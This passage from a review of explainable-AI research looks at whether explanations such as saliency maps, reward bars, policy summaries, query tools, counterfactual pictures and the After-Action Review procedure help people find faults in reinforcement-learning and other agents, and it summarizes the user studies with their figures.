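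A shallow understanding can still be useful. Keil (2010) points out in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may have similar gaps in their knowledge, and science still works. A caregiver who knows roughly what a medical system considers, and the limits of that knowledge, may be in a better position than one who has read a detailed explanation and overestimates what it covers.

### Beliefs that survive the evidence

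A wrong structural model can be worse than none, because it leads the user to look for the fault in the wrong place. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) reports a six-week study in an office where screens outside four managers' doors showed how interruptible each manager was, on a scale from red to green. The system estimated this from signs such as typing and talking. In repeated interviews, eight employees described how they thought the system worked.

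One employee believed throughout that the manager set the color by hand. When the screen was red although the manager was free, the employee suggested that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". The employee was attributing an error in the system's estimate to the manager's forgetfulness. This employee's version of the screen even listed the signals behind each estimate, but the employee took the list as the manager's justification for the color.

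The others also kept roughly the same picture of the system's structure from week to week. They did drop many of their early guesses about its inputs, sometimes wrongly. One wrongly decided that the system didn't use sound because the screen hadn't changed after she had a conversation in the office. The list of signals made no detectable difference to either kind of belief, although with eight people only a large difference would have shown up.

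Tullio and colleagues suspect that the list was too low-level, since it showed which signals mattered but not how the system combined them or what it had learned from earlier data. Kulesza's 2012 lesson explained such things before people had formed their own theories, which may be why it worked, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Does a background in AI help?

People who know about AI can read too much into an explanation, even though they should need less of one. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without an AI background three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. All three robots took the same actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed the Q-values that determined its choice, which are its learned estimates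 of how good each available action is.

Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the group with an AI background was more inclined to do so. A Q-value shows which action the robot rated highest, but not what about the boulders or the lava led to that rating, so it gives little help to a person who wants to know why the rating is wrong. The study suggests that technical training alone doesn't keep people from assuming that precise numbers are informative, though it measured how people perceived the robots, not whether they could find faults.

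### Users of conversational agents

*Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent* (2024) reports that there had been little research on how people picture conversational agents that help them with tasks. The users it studied had varied and sometimes conflicting mental models of the same agent, and the accuracy of those models affected how the interaction went. This is consistent with the older studies, but a smoother conversation doesn't show that users can locate faults correctly. Tests of debugging tools for language-model agents, covered later, measure developers' comprehension and fault finding more directly.

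A lesson like AuPair's could probably teach users how such an agent's scaffold works, but nobody can describe the language model's inference as exactly as Kulesza and colleagues described their recommender.

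## Which explanations of an agent's decisions reveal which faults?

Most explanations of an agent's decision cover one part of how the agent reached it, such as the inputs that mattered or the gains it expected, so they can only reveal faults in that part. Researchers developed the main kinds of explanation on game-playing agents and simulated robots, mostly between 2017 and 2023. The user studies from those years are small, and several measured how well people understood an agent rather than whether they found its faults.

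### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an agent's input that most affected its decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Their method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the agent's neural network on the altered image, and measures how much the output changes:

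saliency of a patch = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the action scores)

Suppose the network scores "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 1.0. If blurring the ball changes these scores to 1.0 and 2.0, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring a corner of the screen only lowers the "left" score to 1.9, the corner's saliency is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Repeating this across the screen produces a saliency map. The user sees it as a colored overlay on a video of the game, with a second color marking the patches that affected the agent's estimate of its future score.

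Maps like these can expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reasons. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained such agents to predict a strong player's moves, with hint pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move the player would make. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both kinds scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. Their maps differed clearly, because the first kind's decisions depended on the hints. Those agents would presumably play badly without the hints.

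The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The students watched first without the maps and then with them, and said each time which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35% | 58% |
| The agent with the hints | 48% | 26% |
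| Can't tell | 16% | 16% |

Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. But students generally wrote that they had switched because the other agent depended on "the green dots", which suggests that the maps caused most of the improvement. About four in ten still didn't pick the right agent, although the shortcut was visible.

The maps also helped the researchers diagnose a fault they hadn't planted. The player in Ms. Pac-Man has to avoid ghosts, but the researchers' agents failed to, and the maps showed that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts at all. The maps didn't show why, but the researchers then found the probable cause in the training rewards, which gave an agent zero instead of a penalty when a ghost caught it.

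A saliency map doesn't show what the agent has learned about a highlighted object, and people tend to supply their own interpretation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had any further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

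Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims by changing the game itself:

- Strong Breakout agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the maps highlight it, so it is natural to conclude that the agent aims at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency changed with its position. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, it should have stayed about the same.
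- In the maze game Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was highlighted almost throughout, as if the agent used it as a guide. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed.
- Enemies close to the player seemed to be highlighted more than distant ones. Measurements found no meaningful relationship between distance and saliency.

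Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but can't explain an agent's behavior by themselves. They recommend turning each map into a falsifiable claim that states which feature the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned from that feature, and what behavior should follow.

The experiments don't show that the maps were wrong. The pixels around the tunnel may really have affected that decision, but the agent may have learned something narrower than "aim at tunnels", such as how to respond to a gap in one particular place. Someone who trusted the obvious reading of the map would miss that fault. The study also covered only two games, so it doesn't show how often such readings are wrong.

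Tests with image classifiers suggest that people struggle even to tell that a system is faulty from such maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that had learned to rely on the background. Most people noticed that the second classifier's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied 200 people and told only one group which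 shortcuts a classifier might be using. None of the three kinds of explanation tested was effective for the other group. Only one kind helped the informed group, a measure of how much the classifier depends on a concept the user names, and it helped only with visible shortcuts. Later work is a little more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that first testing how faithful each method is to the classifier can help users choose a better one. Both papers evaluate the explanation methods and don't show whether people would do better with them.

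### Reward decomposition

An agent can respond to all the right objects and still misjudge what will come of an action. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning choose by Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects from action a in situation s. Reward decomposition splits this number into named parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Before training, the developers divide the rewards into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. The agent learns a separate estimate Q_c for each type c and takes the action whose estimates have the highest total. For each possible action, the user sees one bar per type, showing that type's estimate. The bars for an action add up to exactly the total the agent uses to choose, so the explanation is sound in the sense of the previous studies. However, the types the developers chose limit how informative it is.

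Suppose an agent that controls a tank can attack a large or a small enemy fort:

| Expected points from | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +60 | +30 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +90 | +70 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −80 | −20 |
| Total | 70 | 80 |

The agent attacks the small fort. Someone who sees only the totals, 70 for the large fort and 80 for the small one, has no reason to object. But a person who also sees the parts, and knows that neither attack can harm a friendly fort, can tell that the penalties in the third row are wrong. Without them the totals would be 150 and 100, and the agent should have attacked the large fort. If both penalties had been −80, the totals would have been 70 and 20, and the agent would have made the right choice despite the fault.

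Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar fault in the agent they studied and called it paranoia. The agent expected heavy losses from damage to its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it sometimes tried random actions, including firing on friends, and its training algorithm counted the losses from future random actions in its estimates. Suppose one training move in twenty hits a friend and loses 100 points, for an average loss of 5 points a move. If each later move counts 90% as much as the one before, as it did for this agent, the expected loss from all later moves is 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 45 points. The agent kept these estimates after training, even though it no longer made random moves. It apparently never attacked a friend if it had any other option, so its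 behavior gave little sign of the fault.

The experiment compared four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The 124 participants had never taken an AI course and weren't computer science majors. Each watched a tank agent make 14 decisions. Before each decision, they predicted which object the agent would attack, and afterwards they saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

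People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither, but people who saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.01). People who had seen saliency maps also did better than those who hadn't, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

Only eight people described the agent's paranoia, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is good evidence that the bars can reveal this kind of fault but usually don't, since only about one in eight of the people who saw them noticed it. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen the maps.

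No type of explanation led to the best predictions overall, and there was no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to combine the tank's health, who was friend or enemy, and the enemies' health. A participant with neither correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health.

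The bars did help people predict one odd habit of the agent, which ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left. In all three situations with an enemy tank, both groups that saw the bars predicted the agent's choice better than the groups that didn't, though in two of the three no group did better than random guessing. The six reward types covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks, which may explain the habit. A user could in principle find an omission like this by noticing that a bar is missing.

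People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only the maps. People who saw both felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of maps and bars would predict, but this comparison isn't quite fair, because people with both explanations had four rows of maps to look at, while people with only maps had one.

Reward bars can't show why an estimate is wrong. The agent may have misread the position, or learned the wrong value for a position it read correctly. This agent also made no explicit forecast of the next position, so its bars couldn't show a false forecast. To find one, people need something like the search tree that the StarCraft agent displayed.

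### Policy summaries and queries

Maps and bars explain one decision at a time, so a fault that occurs only in rare situations may never come up while someone is watching. Policy summaries address this by selecting a few telling moments from many hours of behavior. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, rates the importance of a moment by the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

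importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

For a driving agent in heavy traffic, braking might be worth 10 and accelerating −90, a gap of 100. On an empty road, they might be worth 10 and 9, a gap of 1. The user would see a clip of the heavy traffic because the gap is larger there.

Because these values come from the agent itself, the summary can miss faults. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, it will assign braking and accelerating about the same value, and the summary will probably leave out the moment the user most needs to see.

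Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, let the user choose the clips instead. ASQ-IT has a library of recorded runs, and the user picks from menus how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The tool turns these choices into a formula and searches the recordings for clips that satisfy it. For example, a user might want clips that start with the agent's car behind another car in lane 1, end in lane 4, and have it behind some car throughout:

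(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)

In a first study, 40 people with no background in AI matched queries to clips and descriptions. They got about 90% of the answers right on four of the six questions. Some misunderstood or ignored the part of a query about what should happen between the start and the end.

In a second study, 13 participants who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning tried to find faults in driving agents. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Each faulty agent combined two driving agents. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in lane 2 with another car directly above it on the screen, and then the second took over.

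Participants first had to pick the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users got it right, most of them as soon as they queried the correct option. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to turn up, and said they mostly chose the trigger they had seen most often.

In the next, harder task, participants saw two clips of an agent that suddenly began trying to hit other cars, guessed what had triggered this, and then used their tool to check. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their guesses; four of them got closer to the right answer, and the other two did no better or worse. Four of the eight ended up giving the exact trigger. Only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users revised her guess, and she ended up further from the answer. Three of the five considered the right trigger but settled for a more general answer that was only partly right.

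Thirteen people are too few to measure the size of ASQ-IT's advantage, but an advantage is plausible because its users could search for clips that would prove them wrong, while the other group could watch only the clips they were given. However, the planted faults suited the tool, since its menus included the lanes and positions that triggered them. A fault that depended on speed or on the distance to other cars would have been harder to find, and people in the first study asked for both to be added. A query also finds only the situation in which an agent goes wrong, not the reason.

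### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate a picture of that different situation. The agent has a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, predicts what came before. The user names the action the agent should have taken, the first network predicts the result, and the second works backwards from that result to a situation in which the agent would have taken that action.

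In their experiment, 70 people watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game world. The researchers had changed something in each scene, and participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the treated group also saw a generated picture of what the agent had expected. The other 33 people were the control group.

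| What the researchers had done | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked the way to an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenes | 65% | 27% |

All these differences are significant. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The pictures did not significantly change how long people took, which averaged 3.6 minutes a scene with them and 3.7 without. People who saw the pictures reported less mental effort and more satisfaction. They also reported more trust, even though the agent had failed in every video they watched.

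This is the strongest positive result for any of these methods, but the kind of fault was unusually well suited to the method. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, so a picture of what the agent expected was roughly a picture of the scene before they changed it. Participants could find the answer by comparing two images. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked as well, but the study had no group that saw one. The study also doesn't show that users can find a fault in an agent's values. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could use the pictures to change an agent's behavior by rearranging its surroundings, but they haven't tested this.

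Simulations can also show what would have happened. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that answers questions about simulated self-driving cars. A language model receives a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" and sends commands to a simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently, or ask what one was doing at a certain time. In one example, it removed vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. It then made vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, which was slower and less safe. After up to ten such rounds, it wrote that vehicle 0 had changed lanes because vehicle 1 was blocking its path.

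Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten traffic scenes. No people took part. Another language model rated the explanations and used them to predict what the cars would do. Compared with explanations that the same five models wrote without a simulator, the results were mixed:

| Measure | Better with AXIS | Worse with AXIS | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness | 5 models | 0 | 0 |
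| Predicting the car's goal | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicting its next action | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Rated preference | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The gains in correctness were between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They may be overstated, because the researchers scored AXIS on its best-rated explanation from all rounds, while the models without a simulator apparently had one attempt.

The failures matter more for locating faults, because a person looking for a fault is often asking about behavior that makes no sense. In two scenes another driver behaved irrationally, and the language models mostly failed to account for this. They seemed to treat every driver as following the rules of the road, so they never simulated one who didn't. In three scenes with hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden vehicle's influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current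 ones may do better, but someone would have to test them. The method also needs a simulator that reproduces how the agents behave, including their faults.

Language models have begun to write policy summaries too. Gyevnár and colleagues describe SySLLM, a 2025 system that uses recordings of an agent to write a summary of its usual behavior. The summaries matched experts' observations, but the developers had tested SySLLM only in simple grid worlds.

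Even a correct explanation may not help much if it only identifies the failed action. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed 45 people videos of a simulated household robot failing to fetch things. One group got no explanation, another was told which action had failed (for example, the robot "could not move its arm to the desired object"), and a third was also told why (for example, the object was too far away). Both explanations helped people identify the failed action. But people who were told the reason chose the right remedy significantly more often than either of the other groups, and being told only the action didn't make finding a remedy feel significantly easier than getting no explanation. This fits Parnin and Orso's observation that programmers often kept searching after clicking on the faulty line.

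The researchers wrote those explanations themselves, and they knew the answers. When they trained a neural network to produce the same sentences, it chose the right one 90% of the time on average. But when the robot's motors had malfunctioned, the network chose a sentence describing normal movement in about 20% of cases, which would lead a user to look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Matching the explanation to the fault

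Users rarely know in advance what kind of fault to look for, which is a reason to offer more than one kind of explanation, though preferably not all on screen at once. Queries over recorded runs and simulations are probably the easiest to adapt to language-model agents, because they don't depend on reward estimates or pixels. These agents' written reasoning is another kind of explanation, but it has its own problems.

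An asterisk marks the combinations that researchers have tried with users. The other entries are inferences from what each method computes.

| Explanation | Relies on the wrong input | Misjudges the value of an outcome | Goes wrong only in certain situations | Surroundings have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Suggests it* | No | Only if the user views such a moment | Poor at showing what is missing |
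| Reward bars | No | Yes, if the outcome has its own bar* | Only if the user views such a moment | No |
| Policy summary | No | No | If the agent's own values single out the moment* | If a selected clip shows it |
| Query tool | Indirectly | No | Yes, if the menus can describe the situation* | If a recorded run includes it |
| Picture of what the agent expected | Possibly | No | Only if the user views such a moment | Yes* |
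| Simulator queries | Yes, by removing the input | Partly | If the simulator reproduces the fault | If the simulator includes the change |

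## Does a review procedure help users find faults that explanations alone do not?

Someone who has an explanation of an agent's decision still has to work out which part to check first, what to compare it with and when to stop. A group at Oregon State University, which had also run the tank experiment with saliency maps and reward bars, came to think that this took up much of its participants' effort. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that people had to form a picture of the agent and also invent a process for forming it. So the group gave them a process called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). In its only controlled test, people who followed the procedure found nearly three times as many faults as people who saw the same explanations without it, but they still missed more than three-quarters of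 the faults.

### From Army debriefings to AI agents

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to discuss training exercises. A leader collects information about the exercise, restates its objectives and asks the soldiers open questions about what happened. The group agrees on an account, discusses what went wrong and why, and makes a plan for the next exercise. Fire services and hospitals have since adapted the method. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall.

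Those studies concerned people's performance, and a soldier can answer questions about why he turned left. An AI agent that plays a game can't, so in AAR/AI an explanation display has to supply the reasons. The other big change is that one person does the reviewing instead of a team. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, first tried the procedure with users, in these seven steps:

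| Step | Question | What participants did in the first study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How will the review work? | Learned the game and the display from a researcher |
| 2 | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Learned this from the researcher too |
| 3 | What should happen? | Said what they thought should happen in the next three rounds |
| 4 | What did happen? | Watched the rounds and described them |
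| 5 | Why did it happen? | Gave a reason, noted anything good, bad or interesting on a card, then studied the agent's explanation |
| 6 | What should change? | Suggested improvements and said whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them |
| 7 | What are the overall lessons? | Filled in a questionnaire |

Steps 3 to 6 form a loop, which the reviewer repeats for each decision or group of decisions.

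### The agent and its search tree

All the group's AAR/AI studies used the StarCraft II agent described earlier, which plays Tug-of-War. Each player has two bases, one in each of two lanes. Players receive money every round and can spend it on extra income or on buildings that each produce one soldier per round. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings (which explode on contact), and banelings against marines. The soldiers march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

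After ranking the possible purchases and predicting what follows from them, the agent evaluates the leaves, which are the positions at the ends of its search tree. For each of the four bases, its evaluation network estimates the chance that the base will be destroyed and the chance that it will be the weakest at the end. These eight probabilities add up to 100%, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the four for enemy bases.

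It then chooses by minimax, which means picking the purchase whose worst outcome is best. In this invented example, the opponent has two possible replies:

| Agent's purchase | Chance of winning if opponent buys marines | Chance if opponent buys immortals | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two marines | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| One baneling | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The agent buys the baneling. If its evaluation network had wrongly estimated 95% instead of 40%, the worst case for two marines would have been 70%, and the agent would have bought the marines. If the network had wrongly estimated 95% instead of 70%, the tree would have contained a fault, but the worst case would still have been 40% and the agent would still have bought the baneling.

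Dodge, Khanna and colleagues contrast the Tug-of-War agent with AlphaZero, a program that searches in a similar way to play chess and Go. AlphaZero has the exact rules for how each move changes the board. The Tug-of-War agent instead learned from recorded games what tends to follow a purchase, so its search tree can contain positions that the game doesn't allow.

The display in the controlled test had a row for each of five purchases: the two the agent rated highest, the two it rated lowest and one from the middle. From left to right, each row showed the agent's purchase in blue, the opponent's expected purchase in orange and a small picture of the predicted position, then the same three items for the following round. The row ended with bars for the eight probabilities and a sentence giving the agent's chance of winning.

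A person has to compare the number of buildings with the number of soldiers in the next picture to find the prediction fault described earlier, in which a single building produces two immortals. Finding the valuation fault, in which the chances of winning are flipped, requires comparing neighboring rows. The agent predicts in the other rows that it will win by destroying the enemy's top base, but in the faulty row it predicts that it will lose its own bottom base.

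### The controlled test

Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 by coin flip to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched the same game online, knew that the agent would lose, and looked for problems in two of its decisions. The explanation of each decision contained five faults, and people could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each decision.

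| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's move | Predict the move | Predict the move |
| After the move | What did the agent do, why, and what would you change? | What did the agent do? |
| For each problem found | Mark the place and say what is wrong, why, and what should change | Mark the place and describe the problem |
| Labels | Optional label in the person's own words | None |
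| Order | Finish one row before starting another | Any order |

The group without the procedure therefore still did one of its steps, the prediction. Dodge and colleagues suggested in 2021 that predicting first gets people to think about the right move instead of going along with the agent. If so, both groups benefited from predicting, and the test measures only what the other steps add.

The researchers didn't define a problem for the participants, and told them, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." They then scored the reports against their list of ten faults. Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place and one for describing what was wrong, with half a point for a partial description. Reporting the same fault twice earned nothing extra. The measures were:

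recall = points ÷ (2 × number of faults)

precision = points ÷ (2 × number of reports)

Suppose a participant named Dana submits 12 reports. One marks the flipped probabilities and describes them fully (2 points). One marks the extra immortal but describes it only partly (1.5). A third marks the right place for another fault but gives a wrong description (1). One repeats the first report and eight match nothing on the list. Dana has 4.5 points, so her recall is 4.5/20 = 22.5% and her precision is 4.5/24 = 18.75%. That makes her a fairly average member of the group with the procedure:

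| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, prediction faults | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, valuation faults | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall is large, at 1.12 standard deviations, and very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001). The difference in precision is about half a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.046). For each of the ten faults, more people found it with the procedure than without.

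Khanna and colleagues also write that people with the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. This overstates the benefit, because the figure, 5.9, is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it), which is larger here than the ratio of probabilities. Average recall was 2.9 times as high with the procedure.

On average, people with the procedure submitted 6.9 more reports than the other group and earned credit equivalent to 1.5 more faults. That is about 0.22 faults per extra report, compared with about 0.13 per report in the other group. The extra reports were, if anything, better than the other group's, which suggests that people with the procedure were not simply reporting indiscriminately.

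Precision was low in both groups, partly because of how the researchers measured it. Repeated reports of the same error lowered it. Any complaint about the agent's strategy, even a sensible one, also lowered it because the list of faults contained only objective errors.

### How much of this would carry over?

Finding 23% of the faults would be a poor result for a test pilot deciding when to override an airplane, and the experiment's task was easier than the pilot's. The researchers chose decisions they knew contained faults, and they cut the explanation down to a small part of the agent's full tree that included all ten faults.

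The researchers had also enlarged nine of the faults, because pilot participants rarely noticed them at their natural size. In the fault with flipped probabilities, for example, they changed a predicted win into a predicted loss. The one fault they did not enlarge was a single marine missing from one of three predictions that should have matched, and no participant without the procedure found it. Most faults at their natural size may be similarly hard to find.

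The task was also harder because participants had only a short lesson on the game and the display, sessions lasted two hours, and nobody told them whether a reported problem was real. At least one participant given the procedure scored 14 of the 20 points, so a newcomer could find most of the faults in the display. Someone who reviewed the same agent every week might do much better than the average participant, but no study has followed users for that long.

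Reviewing in a group, as the Army did, might also help, because a single reviewer can miss faults that others would notice. If each of five reviewers independently had a 23% chance of finding a given fault, at least one of them would find it 73% of the time (1 − 0.77⁵), compared with 34% for five people with the other group's 8% chance. A real team would do worse than this because some faults are hard for everybody to find. Somebody would also have to sort through about 66 reports, most of them wrong.

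### Why did the procedure help?

The experiment can't show which part of the procedure produced the benefit, because the groups differed in the questions, the labels and the order of work at once. People with the procedure also spent significantly longer on both decisions, which may explain some of the benefit. A group required to spend the same time without the procedure would have helped separate the effect of the procedure from that of the extra time.

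Participants didn't seem to find the extra work much of a burden. On a standard workload questionnaire, the groups' ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance did not differ significantly. But 14 of the 65 participants didn't fill it in, and with so few answers the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Khanna and colleagues favor self-explanation as the reason. Education researchers have found that students learn better when they explain material to themselves, and questions such as "why did it happen?" prompt people to do this. The labels are the main evidence. Some people just numbered their problems or wrote things like "bored", but others named a general pattern, such as "bad prediction" or "battlefield counting issues". Three kinds of label went with higher scores:

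| Kind of label | Example | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about AI or the explanation | "overconfidence top lane" | 0.54 |
| Counting or arithmetic | "number off" | 0.50 |
| Ideas from the game | "nexus health" (the health of a base) | 0.46 |

The other kinds had small negative correlations. Writing "bad prediction" once may well lead a person to look for more bad predictions, but it is at least as likely that people who already understood the tree found more faults and named them better. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone with the procedure had the option to label.

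A simpler possibility is that the procedure made people more thorough. The researchers cited research on security screening and added labels partly to encourage consistent searching. The rule about finishing a row would have had a similar effect. Someone who works through a display row by row will check more of it, whether or not they understand the agent any better. The doubling in the number of reports fits this possibility well, but it also fits self-explanation, because people who think harder about each row may see more wrong with it.

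Why the procedure helps bears on whether people need to understand an agent to find its faults. If it improves their mental models, they should also predict the agent better in new situations, whereas if it works like a checklist, they should only get better at searching the display in front of them. Khanna and colleagues measured the faults people found, not their mental models, so their result is good evidence that a procedure helps but weak evidence about why. My guess is that it does a bit of both, but comparing the full procedure with the row-by-row rule alone would provide much better evidence.

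### The procedure still needs a good explanation

The earlier studies were small and had no group without the procedure, but they show how people respond to its questions. In the first, Mai and colleagues asked 11 students to think aloud as they reviewed every third decision in a 22-round game. Many said the questions kept their thinking organized or logical. Some found them repetitive, and one experienced player thought they added nothing.

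Mai and colleagues sorted the students' remarks by the kind of information in them and found that the mix differed for each question. For example, 71 of the 122 remarks answering "what should happen" were about what the agent could do next, and 56 of the 114 answering "what changes would you make" were about how to get a different result. The researchers count this variety as a strength, though it is roughly what one would expect from the wording of the questions.

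Asking people why an agent did something can also lead them to invent a reason. Several students became certain that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead. Self-explanation helps only if the explanation is right, and the seven steps include no check for that.

Dodge and colleagues then had 22 students use the procedure on the same agent, with one of two explanations. Half saw a tree with predicted positions, and the other half saw only the possible purchases and their estimated values, which is all that an agent without a predictive model could show.

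| Remarks that drew on the explanation | With predicted positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 23 | 7 |
| Inferences about the agent | 16 | 9 |
| Reports of a fault or confusion | 9 | 4 |

The four reports from people without predicted positions were all disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its money. Some people with the fuller tree identified specific false predictions, such as a wrong number of marines. Both groups answered the same questions, so a procedure evidently can't make up for information that the display leaves out. Even with the fuller tree, ten of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived only moved around the diagram or zoomed in, without opening any more of it.

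### Choosing which decisions to review

In these studies the researchers chose which decisions users reviewed, but a user reviewing a lost game has up to 40 to choose from. *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) extends the procedure to cover this choice. The user first reviews the whole game on a timeline, with charts of the bases' health, the armies in each lane and the agent's predicted chances of winning. They then pick out suspicious rounds, review the decisions made there, and open the search tree only for decisions that still look odd.

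The paper illustrates this with an imagined user, Jane, who reviews a game the agent lost. Jane sees the health of the agent's bottom base start to fall in round 13 and works backwards. In round 11, the opponent bought nine marines for that lane, but the agent had predicted a single immortal. The agent then spent its money in the other lane. Later, Jane notices that the predicted chance of winning swings wildly. She opens the tree and finds two purchases that differ by one marine but have predicted chances of 98.7% and 0.5%.

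Jane blames the network that predicts positions, but Khanna and colleagues classify almost the same pattern as a fault in the network that evaluates positions. Either diagnosis could be right in a given case. To find out which, Jane would have to check whether the two predicted positions differ as much as the two percentages do. So she has found the right place to look, but not necessarily the faulty part of the agent. The scenario draws on the behavior of a real trained agent, but Tabatabai and colleagues present it as an illustration, not as a test with users.

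### Use with language models

There appears to be no replication of the 2022 experiment and no test of AAR/AI with language-model agents. The closest study is of a chatbot. In *How Far Are We?* (Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 11 software engineering students used ChatGPT for three programming tasks and answered a version of the AAR/AI questions before and after each task. Pilot participants had found the questions burdensome and written very little, so the researchers replaced some with multiple-choice questions.

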